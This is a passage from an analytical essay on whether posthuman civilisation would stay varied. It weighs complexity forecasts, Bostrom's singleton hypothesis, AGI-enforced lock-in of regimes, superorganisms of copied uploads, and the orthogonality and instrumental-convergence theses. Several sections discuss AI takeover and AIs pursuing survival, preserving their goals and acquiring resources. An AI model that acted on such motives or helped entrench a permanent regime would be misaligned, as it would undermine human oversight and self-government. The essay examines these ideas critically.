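Aaronson's conjecture applies to closed systems, and Earth is not one. Carroll explains that Earth sends about twenty infrared photons back into space for each photon that arrives from the Sun. The outgoing light carries nearly the same energy as the incoming light but roughly twenty times the entropy. Living things can therefore build and repair intricate bodies while total entropy, including the light's, goes up. This works only because the Sun is a hot spot in a cold sky. If the whole sky were as hot as the Sun,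 Earth would receive far more energy but couldn't use it to maintain anything.

A posthuman society near a star could stay complex for as long as the star kept shining. The Sun has about five billion years left, and the smallest stars can last for trillions. Carroll puts the time until the universe reaches equilibrium at about 10^100 years. A society that had already taken every star within reach would have no outside supply of energy and would eventually run down. If this picture of the universe is correct, thermodynamics rules out variety that lasts forever, but not variety over any period that a society could plausibly plan for.

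An energy supply makes complexity possible without making it likely. The Moon gets about as much sunlight per unit of area as Earth but has no life. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire's essay on the future of technological change, says that complex systems need energy to maintain themselves, but that more energy doesn't necessarily mean more complexity. LePoire points out that a human brain uses about 20 watts, a fifth of what an old light bulb needed. A universe of identical pleasure modules could use the energy of every star and still be simple.

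### When more complexity stops paying

Even a society with plenty of energy might find that greater complexity isn't worth the resources it takes. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies become more complex to solve problems, adding officials, specialists and new kinds of institution. The early additions solve the easiest problems and bring large benefits, while later ones take more resources and achieve less. According to LePoire, Tainter found that a main reason civilisations collapsed was that further complexity used more resources than its benefits justified.

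Defenders of variety usually rely on diminishing returns to the size of a single competitor, while Tainter describes diminishing returns to the complexity of a whole society. If a world had both, many competitors might survive, but each would have a reason to keep its own organisation simple.

Suppose a society gains 100 × √*n* units of resources from *n* specialised institutions, and each institution uses 10 units to run. The net gain grows until there are 25 institutions, and after that each new one uses more than it adds. If each institution needs only 1 unit, perhaps because software does the administration, the limit rises to 2,500. Minds that could coordinate using few resources might therefore sustain much more complexity than any human society has. They would still reach a limit unless they kept reducing the resources each institution needs or finding new problems worth solving.

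A society that reaches the limit of 25 institutions could just stop adding them. It collapses only if it exceeds the limit and then fails to cut back in an orderly way. One way this could happen, LePoire suggests, is that the burdens of new technology appear late, because people take time to adapt and can't foresee all the consequences. A society may therefore commit itself to an arrangement before discovering how much of a burden it is.

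Tainter measured a society's complexity mainly by its number of different parts and specialised roles. He relied on historical cases, and the three he covered in most detail were the western Roman Empire, the lowland Maya, and the people of Chaco Canyon in what is now New Mexico. All three collapsed, so they offer some evidence of how collapse happens but not of how often complex societies avoid it. Bostrom complained about the same kind of sampling bias in artificial life, but here the bias makes simplicity look more likely.

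A collapse can also increase variety between societies. The fall of the western Roman empire left simpler administration in most places, but it also replaced one power with several kingdoms. If Tainter's argument applies to posthumans, it counts most strongly against large, elaborate organisations. It is compatible with many small, simply organised societies, each with its own way of life.

### Forecasts of a peak

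LePoire and the forecaster Theodore Modis both think human society may be near a turning point, after which change would slow. Their forecasts concern roughly the present century, so they can't settle what posthumans would do over millions of years, but they could still matter to the dispute if complexity has a natural peak.

LePoire notes that growth has sometimes been hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, so that the curve would reach infinity on a fixed date. World population followed such a trend for more than 10,000 years but left it in the 1960s, when annual growth peaked at about 2.2 per cent. He expects technological change to slow as well. He found that the fastest-developing topics in fundamental physics were those of the early and middle twentieth century. Some ecosystems become more complex after a fire and then simpler again when water or another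 resource runs short.

LePoire also considers how history might have gone with different energy supplies. He suggests that without coal and oil, industrial growth might have stalled before societies could develop modern solar or nuclear power. If abundant nuclear energy had replaced fossil fuels after the Second World War, rapid change might have continued for longer, unless people couldn't adapt quickly enough. These are reasonable guesses about what fast growth depends on, but they don't show when it will end.

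LePoire says that complexity is neither well defined nor well measured. He uses energy flow as a rough indicator and asks instead about the rate of change. Later he writes that slower change would reduce "the complexity of life", by which he means obsolete skills, uncertainty and inequality. A society could become less stressful in this way while gaining more kinds of institutions and machines. He also gives examples of complexity that moves out of sight, such as the electric car, which has fewer parts than a petrol car and may be simpler to own but depends on difficult battery research. His comparisons make a slowdown plausible, but without a series of measurements they can't show that the complexity of society will peak.

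Modis does offer numbers. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, lists 14 milestones, from the taming of fire to artificial intelligence. He assumes that all of them are equally important, and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. The added complexity is therefore one divided by that time, in arbitrary units. If fire counts as 1, some of the other milestones score as follows:

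| Milestone | Years until the next one | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Taming of fire | 400,000 | 1 |
| First cities and agriculture | 4,620 | 87 |
| Renaissance, printing and scientific method | 287 | 1,400 |
| Industrial revolution | 103 | 3,900 |
| Modern physics, electricity and cars | 46 | 8,700 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor | 46 | 8,700 |
| Internet and genome sequencing | 28 | 14,300 |

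Modis scores the internet and genome sequencing as adding more than 14,000 times as much complexity as fire, but only because the next milestone on his list came so soon afterwards. Nobody examined how complex society was at either date. Leaving artificial intelligence off the list would have lowered the internet's score, even though that omission has nothing to do with the internet. Modis calls the method a heuristic and says that choosing milestones is partly subjective, though he checked his choices against those of prominent scientists.

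Modis then fits a bell-shaped curve to the first thirteen scores. It matches them closely, but it peaks at position 13.71, just beyond the last point he used, so all the data are on the rising side and the decline comes entirely from the shape he chose. The gaps between milestones never get longer, and the only sign of a slowdown is that they have recently shrunk less quickly. Each gap is on average about 45 per cent as long as the one before, but the last three are 46, 46 and 28 years. Modis dates the arrival of AI to 2023. If he had chosen 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the last gap would be 17 years, and the internet's score would be about 65 per cent higher.

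Even if Modis's curve is right, it doesn't clearly predict a fall in complexity. In his formula, the scores are amounts of complexity added, so complexity grows fastest when the scores peak. On his curve, the total at that point is half its final value. Society would then become about twice as complex as it was at the peak and level off, without becoming simpler.

Elsewhere Modis treats complexity itself as the rate at which entropy increases, which would make the scores a measure of complexity and the peak a real turning point. But a society that stopped changing would then have no complexity, however many ways of life it contained. This rate measures how quickly new things appear and is a poor guide to how many old ones remain. Modis also quotes Carroll's 2016 book as saying that complexity is about to decline. But Carroll says in his podcast that the biosphere is nowhere near its limit,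 although a catastrophe could still make it simpler.

Modis also cites population growth as support for his complexity curve. The number of people added to the world each year peaked in 1997, about 23 to 25 years before the curve's peak. That gap is roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. He accepts that this doesn't prove a causal link. The match also depends on measuring growth as a number of people instead of a percentage. The percentage growth rate, which LePoire uses, peaked in the 1960s, more than fifty years before the curve's peak.

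If more people produce more innovation, uploads could break the trend behind the forecast, because a copy of an adult inventor could start work immediately. The number of minds might rise steeply even while the human population shrank. Whether innovation also rose would depend on how different the minds were, since a million copies of one inventor might keep having the same ideas.

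## Whether a single world order would form and last

A single power that ruled everyone could protect many ways of life or eliminate them. Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form such a power. He considered the question open, but thought the claim "more likely true than not". Political units have grown larger for thousands of years, and he thought this trend pointed towards a single one. He also thought that a group with a decisive technological lead could prevent everyone else from catching up. Finally, people might support a singleton if nothing else could solve shared problems such as arms races.

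How long a singleton lasted would matter at least as much as how it formed. One that broke up after 300 years would have little effect on variety over millions of years, unless it had destroyed something that nobody could restore.

### Five thousand years of merging

The anthropologist Robert Carneiro (1970) wrote in *A Theory of the Origin of the State* that people lived in independent bands and villages for their first two million years. Villages began to merge into larger units around 5000 BC, and this sped up until the first state appeared around 4000 BC. In the title of a later lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, Carneiro called this "an irresistible trend".

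A simple count of states can mislead because it gives Vatican City the same weight as Russia, which has almost 40 million times as much land. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, the political scientist Rein Taagepera used an effective number of states, which weights each state by its share of land or population, much as ecologists weight species. Over 5,000 years, this number fell from close to a million to 24 by land area, and from about a thousand to 15 by population. At those average rates, it halves about every 330 years by area and every 825 years by population.

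If the number of states kept falling on this trend, only one would eventually remain. Taagepera originally projected this for around the year 4000. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) gives about 3700 by area and 5000 by population. The 1,300-year gap between the newer dates suggests that the trend can give only a rough date.

The membership of the United Nations, by contrast, has grown from 51 states in 1945 to 193 today. Part of the increase comes from countries that already existed in 1945 but joined later, as Switzerland did in 2002. Many of the new members are also so small that they barely affect the effective number. But the break-up of the large empires raised it. In the late nineteenth century the British Empire held more than a fifth of the world's land and the Russian Empire about a sixth. These two alone kept the effective number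 below 15, however the rest was divided. Taagepera's later figure of 24 therefore means that the world became less concentrated in the twentieth century, even after weighting states by size.

A reversal of this length doesn't refute a trend that takes 330 years to halve the number of states. Chase-Dunn, Niemeyer and Alvarez report in *Changes and Cycles in the Scale of Settlements and Polities* that all systems of competing polities swing between more and less centralisation, while the total number of polities has fallen over the long term. Taagepera found three sudden increases in the size of polities, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600. If a new technology of administration caused a fourth, a world state could arrive long before the projected dates, but a curve fitted to the past can't show whether that will happen.

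The same history gives much less reason to expect that a world state would last. Large polities have typically stayed above half their peak size for only 130 years. If a world state had an even chance of surviving each period of 130 years, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about one in 200. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because outside rivals helped to bring down many empires and a world state would have none. But empires also broke up because provinces rebelled or heirs divided them, and a lack of outside rivals would not prevent that.

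Carneiro's explanation of the trend also suggests where it might stop. He argued that early states arose where mountains, deserts or sea enclosed the farmland, so a village that lost a war couldn't move away and had to submit. In the Amazon basin, where land was plentiful, defeated villages moved away and stayed independent. Earth is now enclosed in this sense, because nearly all its habitable land belongs to some state, but space is not. The trend may therefore be good evidence about a society confined to one planet but poor evidence about one that can leave.

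### Strength and need

A decisive lead would produce a singleton only if the leader used it to stop others from developing anything that could threaten it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. The United States had few bombs at first, and a war to disarm a recent ally would have been terrible even for the winner. The example shows that a country can have the world's most powerful weapon without ruling the world. A future leader in AI might not hold back, however, because its lead might be much larger and might allow it to disarm its rivals with little violence.

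Bostrom's argument from shared problems has a slightly better historical record. He pointed out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew directly out of world wars, and thought that another catastrophe might increase support for a singleton. Neither organisation came close to being one. After wars that killed tens of millions of people, governments agreed to talk to each other regularly but kept their independence. The United Nations can't tax people directly or move borders as it chooses, and any of five countries can veto a decision of its Security Council.

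The argument is also somewhat circular. Countries that don't trust each other enough to limit their weapons would have to trust each other even more to create a power that could disarm them all. Bostrom acknowledged that people might resist a singleton if its risks outweighed its benefits. A shared problem gives everyone a reason to want a solution, but creating a singleton also requires a guarantee that it will do what its founders agreed.

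### Rulers who do not die

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that software could provide such a guarantee. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can. Lock-in is a state of affairs that later generations cannot change. The philosopher William MacAskill summarises and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

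Suppose a dominant power wants to preserve a constitution forever. It trains an AGI that understands the constitution and whose only goal is to enforce it. It puts the AGI in charge of the police and army, or builds police and military machines that obey the constitution and consult the AGI about unclear passages. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. Because the working copies might change as they learn from experience, the power periodically reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain what the American constitution means.

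Human regimes have had no such original to consult. Their founders die, their successors want different things, and their institutions gradually come to serve other purposes. MacAskill thinks technology could remove each of these causes of change. Uploads and AGIs would not age, and a ruler could be copied into every important job, as if Stalin had filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers who wanted successors could design them to share their values. They could also design the population to approve of the regime, and would then hardly need surveillance. Even people who kept control of their own minds might choose to make a belief or loyalty permanent, especially if their neighbours expected it.

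The world around a regime might change less too. Inventions have often upset the balance of power, but a society that had already discovered everything useful would face no new ones. It could also predict floods, diseases and its own mistakes much better. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest.

A regime wouldn't need all these tools at the start. It might secure its power for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk falls. Suppose each term is twice as long as the one before, and the regime has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first. If that risk halves with each new term, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 10 per cent per term,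 the regime will eventually fall. Its chance of surviving ten terms, or about 10,000 years, is 35 per cent.

MacAskill supports his claim that rulers would attempt this by listing many who tried to eliminate rival beliefs. Pope Innocent III, for example, began a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared by 1350. The example is good evidence of motive. It also shows that a power can permanently remove a way of life without lasting forever itself, so even a short-lived singleton could permanently reduce variety.

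### An army of one person

An earlier paper, Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), describes how uploads might enforce a constitution without any machine smarter than a human. It defines a superorganism as a group of related uploads, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims. The members could all be copies of one person, as the cells of a body are copies of one cell.

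Such a group would be unusually productive. People work best only when they are rested and interested. A superorganism could save one of its members in that state, start a fresh copy for every short job, and delete the copy once it had finished. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times for jobs that take less than about an hour. The group could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best student and delete the rest. Most people would object to being deleted, but some might see it as no worse than forgetting an evening. Philosophers were asked in a survey about a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies.

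Competition would reward this willingness. If owners could copy uploads freely, they would keep making more until an upload earned barely enough to pay for its hardware. A group with a modest advantage in productivity could then outbid the others for computers, and those who refused deletion could no longer afford to run. A country might ban superorganisms, but if economies doubled every few weeks, as Shulman thought possible, a country that allowed them could soon become far stronger. It might also be more willing to fight. In his example, a surprise attack destroys the enemy, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attackers. Ordinary people would consider this a disaster, but a superorganism could use the captured hardware to replace its losses.

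The same methods could staff a government. Its founders would test a person's loyalty exhaustively, save that person's state, and make billions of copies to serve as soldiers, officials and police. They would soon replace each copy with a fresh one made from that state, before its opinions could drift. There could be one officer for every other resident. Shulman thought such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

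It could also help countries trust each other. Suppose two rival states want to limit weapons, and each is governed by copies of one person. They could form joint inspection teams with copies from both sides and run them inside a program that both sides could examine. The inspectors would send only short, public messages, so it would be hard to hide codes in them. Regularly restoring the inspectors to earlier saved versions would make them forget any military secrets they had seen. If more states joined, they could form a singleton without conquest, and the treaty could protect each member's way of life.

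Hanson was not convinced. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that evolution and human organisations both produce much more agreement about values on small scales than on large ones. Values differ less between the parts of one brain than between the members of a family, and less within a firm than within a nation. Even people who agree perfectly about values can coordinate badly and get in each other's way. He also thought that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits with fewer resources. For example, an upload that didn't care about any larger group could still agree, before being copied, that the copy would stop running when it could no longer pay.

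Hanson's strongest objection concerns learning. If copies do different jobs, each adapts to its own, and it may be impossible to combine what they learn in one mind. A government that keeps resetting everyone to the same saved state loses this knowledge. If it instead saves a trained copy for each job, it soon has thousands of different minds and must check the loyalty of every one. Hanson expected teams of copies to be somewhat larger than today's teams, because it would be efficient to train one upload intensively for a job and then copy it. But he saw no reason for a team to grow to include the whole world, so a market could contain many superorganisms without any of them ruling it.

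### What could break it from inside

Bostrom thought that cryptography might make a singleton less likely, especially one that relied on central control. A message that takes little work to encrypt can be practically impossible to decrypt without the key. Keys are commonly 128 binary digits long. A computer that tried a trillion trillion keys every second would need about eleven million years to try them all, and each extra digit would double the time. People who lived and traded mostly through computers could therefore hide their plans from a much more powerful government.

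Encryption gives uploads weaker protection, because whoever controls the hardware that runs a mind may be able to read its thoughts before it encrypts them. Cryptography would help most if people owned their own computers. It could also help a singleton, since distant officials could use digital signatures to confirm that an order was genuine or that nobody had altered their copy of the constitution.

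Identical officials would also be less likely to split into factions. Human rulers depend on generals and ministers who have their own ambitions, whereas Shulman's officials would all have the same ones. But Yudkowsky's warning about shared design flaws also applies here. An argument that persuades one copy to rebel would probably persuade the others, so a uniform army might have fewer small mutinies but a greater risk of the whole force changing sides at once. Mixing several lineages would reduce that risk but make factions more likely again.

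Values might change even if nobody rebelled. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post about MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argued that living forever doesn't by itself keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, but their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but programmers keep having to alter it, and Hanson wrote that it "consistently rots".

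Software stops working over time mainly because the machines and other programs it relies on change or disappear, even if its own code is intact. MacAskill could reasonably reply that in the distant future these surroundings would stop changing, because there would be nothing left to invent. But a regime would first have to get through a period of very rapid invention, when its enforcers would constantly meet new situations and have to keep learning. Its values would be most likely to change during this period, while it was still trying to make them permanent.

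Hanson also doubted that trying to prevent a bad lock-in would be safe. MacAskill had proposed that humanity spend centuries debating its values before doing anything irreversible, with limits on how far any one country could dominate the others. Hanson answered that a body strong enough to enforce such limits might lock in values itself, and that he expected values to converge much faster under central regulation than under competition. He forecasts that a singleton would last a very long time but not forever, because he expects any civilisation from Earth to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

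### Two hundred thousand years for an answer

The disc of the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so someone who sent a message from one side to the other would wait at least 200,000 years for an answer. By then, the situation that prompted the message would probably have ended. A government on one side could not direct events on the other, and the two sides would act together only if they already had the same goals and had kept them.

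For minds that think quickly, distance could be a problem even within the solar system. If an upload ran a million times as fast as a human brain, the eight hours needed to send a question to Neptune and get an answer would feel like about 900 years. This is several times as long as large states have typically kept even half their territory.

Settlers could take instructions along, but these would soon be out of date. A ship travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take about 1,010 years to reach a star 1,000 light-years away. A radio message could overtake it only if someone sent it within ten years of the launch, so the settlers would arrive knowing nothing that people at home had learned in the last thousand years. They could keep listening, but every message would be a thousand years old, and its senders would have known nothing about the settlement.

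Even very reliable settlers would not all stay loyal. Suppose people have settled a hundred billion star systems, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of abandoning the common goals in any thousand years. About a hundred systems would do so every thousand years, and about 20,000 would do so in the 200,000 years it takes to send a message across the galaxy and get a reply. The centre could not respond in time. Neighbouring systems might be only a few light-years away and could act without waiting for orders, but they would have to be loyal themselves and strong enough to win.

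MacAskill suggests that star systems may be far easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever settled a system first could keep it indefinitely. A singleton could then never retake a rebel system, and its survival would depend entirely on how faithfully settlers kept their goals. But the defenders' advantage would also protect independent powers from each other. If ten groups with different ways of life each took a tenth of the stars and none of them changed, the effective number of strategies would stay at ten. If the stars were auctioned and the group that was richest at the time bought nine tenths of them, the effective number would stay at about 1.2. So variety might depend mostly on how people divided the stars at the start, even with no singleton to preserve the division.

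It therefore matters a great deal whether a singleton forms before settlers leave for space. A singleton that formed first could choose the goals of every settler, but if rival groups launched first, a later singleton on Earth could never catch their ships. Shulman thought that uploads would probably try to create a singleton if they could do so before dispersal in space made it infeasible. They might not have long. MacAskill estimates that in minutes or hours the Sun gives off enough energy to send small ships at close to the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy and to every other galaxy within reach. Each ship could carry an AGI and small machines to build an industry on arrival.

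J. N. Nielsen, in an essay for the spaceflight site Centauri Dreams, expects space settlement to split humanity into many branches. On Earth, Nielsen argues, everyone faces the same planetary limits, so civilisations that would otherwise have developed differently end up resembling each other. People also have one body and a limited lifespan, which forces them to choose between alternatives. He expects that as technology removes these limits, groups will make different choices and history will divide repeatedly. He adds that there could be a different kind of transhumanism for each human limitation to overcome, and for each combination of them. If groups could keep or remove ten limitations independently, there would be 1,024 possible combinations.

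Nielsen gives a good account of how much room there would be for difference, but it assumes that settlers are free to choose. A singleton that designed its settlers would deny them that freedom, and they could also lose it in Hanson's race for the stars. The forecast is most convincing for people who leave with different aims, settle without a race, and don't copy themselves exactly.

### What a copy has to preserve

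Both sides accept that a computer can copy a file without error. They disagree over whether exact copies of a mind would keep its goals once they start to learn.

Hanson doubts that anyone can separate the values of a large mind from its other parts. He thinks Shulman pictures those values as a small file that stays the same while the rest of the mind changes. If that were so, every colony could carry the same file and keep wanting the same things, whatever it discovered. Hanson argues that when the parts of a large system adapt to different places, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences might take a lot of resources.

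MacAskill's method doesn't need a separate file, because the whole original mind acts as the judge. This answers part of the objection, since identical originals that run in the same way on the same information will reach the same decision, even on opposite sides of the galaxy. But they won't receive the same information. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and two uploads in one colony merge into a single mind. The founders never considered this, so the colony wakes its original, and someone has to decide what to tell it about the case. Another colony, whose first merger ended badly, gives its original a different account and gets a different ruling. Each colony then bases further laws on its own ruling, and 100,000 years later they may enforce very different systems in the name of the same constitution.

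Legal and religious texts have had this problem, since people can copy them accurately for centuries while disagreeing more and more about what they mean. MacAskill sees the American constitution as a partial success, because its liberal values have survived for over 250 years in a modified but recognisable form. That might be enough for a singleton on one planet, where people can compare interpretations and settle disputes. Across a galaxy, small differences would have much longer to grow before anyone noticed them.

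Some goals would be easier to preserve than others. An order to turn everything into paperclips leaves little to interpret, so colonies that never spoke to each other might still carry it out in nearly the same way. An order to let every community flourish would require a new judgment in almost every case. The singletons best able to survive great distances may therefore be those with simple goals. But a simple goal could still allow a varied world. A rule against entering another system without permission is also fairly easy to apply the same way everywhere, and it would leave the inhabitants of each system free to live as they liked.

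## Whether advanced minds come to want the same things

Settlers too far apart to control each other could still end up alike if they all came to want the same things. Two mathematicians on opposite sides of the galaxy can prove the same theorem without communicating. If advanced minds could arrive at goals in the same way, distant colonies could pursue the same ones without force or a shared government. Bostrom allowed for this and counted values that all advanced cultures had come to share as one possible form of singleton.

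If advanced minds come to want the same things, the resulting uniformity might be harder to undo than uniformity imposed by conquest. A conquered people may remember its old way of life and return to it when the conqueror falls, but people who have changed their minds would not want to go back.

### A right answer about goals

In the weeks after Bostrom's post on complexity, members of the mailing list argued about whether advanced minds would come to want the same things. On 2 December Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that he thought human goals had "objectively real analogues", much as what people see usually corresponds to physical objects. Choosing the wrong goal would then be like hallucinating, or believing that the sun and the moon are the same size. He wanted "the real answers" and distrusted the goals people are born with, because they serve evolution's purposes.

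Yudkowsky called his position Externalism. He assumed that each moral question has a unique answer, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion and which nobody yet knows. He concluded that people should create a superintelligence, which could find the answers and act on them. When another member, Alejandro Dubrovsky, suggested that the right answer might differ from one observer to another, Yudkowsky thought this was possible but less plausible. If Dubrovsky was right, perfectly informed minds could all be correct and still want different things.

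In January 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that he did not necessarily believe in objective morality, but that his best course was to act as if it were real. He reasoned that if there were no right answers, nothing he did could be wrong, including acting as though there were. This may be a sensible way to make a decision, but it doesn't help with a forecast, because acting as if right answers exist doesn't make them any more likely to exist.

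Bostrom denied that people know nothing about morality. He wrote that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and that together they could name many other moral truths. He thought they might therefore have duties that conflicted with hurrying towards the Singularity, and that they should wait a year if doing so would greatly improve everyone's chance of surviving it. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't certain even about torture, though he put the chance that it was "not right" at 90 per cent or more. He compared relying on human moral opinion to relying on the old opinion that the Earth is flat. But he accepted that his argument would fail if people did know the moral facts.

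Bostrom's other criticism, which matters more for variety, was that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad but might not be motivated to act on what it knew. Some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he saw no level of intelligence beyond which this becomes impossible. He wanted builders to give superintelligences strong moral drives.

Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that anyone who wrote values into a machine would make mistakes, which would either cancel out or grow as the machine improved itself. He wanted a machine that looked for correct answers instead. Bostrom replied that a superintelligence could work out what people meant by words such as "good", so its builders should make it want to live by that meaning. As a safeguard, he proposed that humans or their descendants could override its other rules by democratic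 vote.

This kind of agreement would make a society uniform only if there is a correct answer, capable minds find it, and they act on it. Finney doubted the first condition. He pointed out that a moral system can be any program that ranks possible actions and that there are infinitely many such programs, and he couldn't see what would single one out. Yudkowsky answered that he could only hope there was an explanation. Bostrom's wicked geniuses are a problem for the last condition, that capable minds act on the answer. A message of January 1999 avoided that problem by defining objective morality as something that "motivates superintelligences", but this doesn't establish that any such morality exists.

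Even if all three steps hold, the correct answer might be that variety is good. If Sandberg was right to treat diverse, complex systems as a fundamental good, minds that agreed with him would fill the world with different things.

By 2009, Yudkowsky had given up the view that people could rely on capable minds to discover the right goals for themselves. He warned in *Value is Fragile* that losing even one part of human values might ruin the future, a warning that would make no sense if he still believed this.

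### Different ends, similar means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed his side of the exchange into two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which is something a mind wants for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A mind could be brilliant at all of these and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

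Someone who shares Yudkowsky's early view could object that moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them. Bostrom answers that a mind might plan perfectly and still lack whatever ability it takes to understand those facts. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning. This is a good defence of the possibility of such a mind, but it depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence" and doesn't show how often minds that master physics and psychology would fail to understand morality.

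Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version in *Arguing Orthogonality, published form*. He first argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist. He then argues that if people can build machines as intelligent as humans, they can give those machines an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build, directly or indirectly. His version is more useful for forecasting because it concerns minds that somebody might build.

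But neither version implies that a society's goals will be varied. If three companies build all the advanced machines, the society may begin with only three sets of goals. Uploads would begin with human goals, and Bostrom thinks that human minds are very similar compared with the range of possible minds. He says that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different but had nearly identical brains. The orthogonality thesis removes one reason to expect uniformity, but how varied the goals are depends on who makes the first minds and what those makers want.

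Human goals are also less definite than a wish to count sand. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2018), lists four possible weak points in Bostrom's theory, including the messiness of human motivation and moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts. Bostrom acknowledges that people often don't know exactly what their final goals are, and that some decide to have a child while expecting this to change what they care about.

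His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some means help with nearly every goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. A mind that wanted to calculate the digits of π or count grains of sand would need energy and computers. Even a mind that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. A mind that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe for extra defences and for computers to plan the planet's affairs.

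Space would take few resources to settle, because one successful self-copying probe could start the whole process. Bostrom therefore expects a superintelligent singleton with almost any goal to spread outwards in a sphere. This gives a reason for Yudkowsky's 1998 guess that every Singularity might look alike from outside.

If both theses are right, minds with different goals would acquire resources in much the same way but use them differently. Their world would become more varied as they shifted resources from acquisition to their goals. Suppose ten minds with unrelated goals have equal territories, and each puts 95 per cent of its resources into the same kinds of probe, power station and computer. If the shared equipment counts as one use and each mind's goal as another, the effective number of uses is only about 1.1. When there is nothing left to acquire, the minds can devote nearly all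 their resources to their goals, and the number rises to almost 10. A universe could therefore look uniform for billions of years before the differences between its minds' goals became visible.

Those differences might last that long, because most minds would have the same reason as Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser to keep their present goals. But Bostrom describes cases in which a mind would change its own goals, and two of them could make minds more alike. A mind that others can't trust will miss good deals, so it might make keeping promises one of its final goals and let its partners inspect the change. A mind might also delete parts of its goals that take up a lot of storage and hardly ever affect a decision. Minds that traded with each other could therefore come to share a few values for practical reasons, whether or not those values were correct, and still differ about everything else.

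Bostrom's forecast is most reliable for a mind without rivals. A latecomer would gain nothing by expanding if others had already claimed all the resources. He also wrote that when minds aren't sure whether they have powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate what they have reason to do in ways nobody fully understands. Neighbouring minds might specialise, hide or make deals instead of all expanding.

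### The same best designs

Minds that need the same things may also build the same machines. Very few ways of shaping metal make something that can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers looked for those few. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill give this example in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), along with animal flight, which evolved more than once. If a society eventually discovered every useful technology, everyone who wanted to do the same job in the same conditions could use the same best design.

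But designs serve different purposes under different conditions. Bostrom points out that a technology is better or worse only in relation to somebody's aims and situation. Mechanical looms made cloth more efficiently, but weavers had good reasons to oppose them because the looms made their skills worthless. A mind setting out on a million-year journey needs a computer that lasts, while a mind that wants an answer today needs a fast one. A singleton might even refuse to develop a useful technology because that technology would help rebels. Complete knowledge would reduce the number of designs for each purpose, but not the number of purposes. Where several designs work equally well, societies could also keep whichever they happened to start with, as countries do with driving on the left or the right.

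The futurist John Smart argues in a 2021 essay for Centauri Dreams that the universe as a whole both evolves and develops. He uses "evolution" for experimentation with unpredictable results and "development" for a process that reliably produces the same stages. Two embryos of the same species will differ in many details, but if they survive, both will grow up and grow old. Civilisations would likewise learn and experience different things but pass through the same large stages. Smart expects them to leave biology behind and become more ethical. He has also proposed that they move into ever smaller and denser spaces until they live in something like black holes, where each might meet all the others and compare what they had learned.

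A reader objected that people share one developmental plan, yet their beliefs and behaviour depend on the culture they grow up in. Smart answered that culture adds variety on top of the plan, and that older people are more predictable than children everywhere. That may be true of organisms, but an embryo develops reliably because selection has acted on countless earlier embryos. Civilisations would need a similar history to develop in the same way, so Smart suggests that the universe itself may reproduce and be subject to selection. His only support for this idea is that several cosmologists think universes replicate. He admits that little science today can prove or disprove his beliefs about where intelligence is heading.

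Smart and Bostrom both expect advanced minds to behave alike, but Bostrom expects them to spread outwards and Smart expects them to turn inwards. Yudkowsky had mentioned both possibilities in 1998 without choosing between them. Bostrom's argument is better because he explains what minds with different goals would gain by expanding. It also requires fewer minds to behave as he predicts. If a thousand civilisations turned inwards and one expanded, the expanding one would still end up with most of the territory.

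### Whether more thought brings agreement

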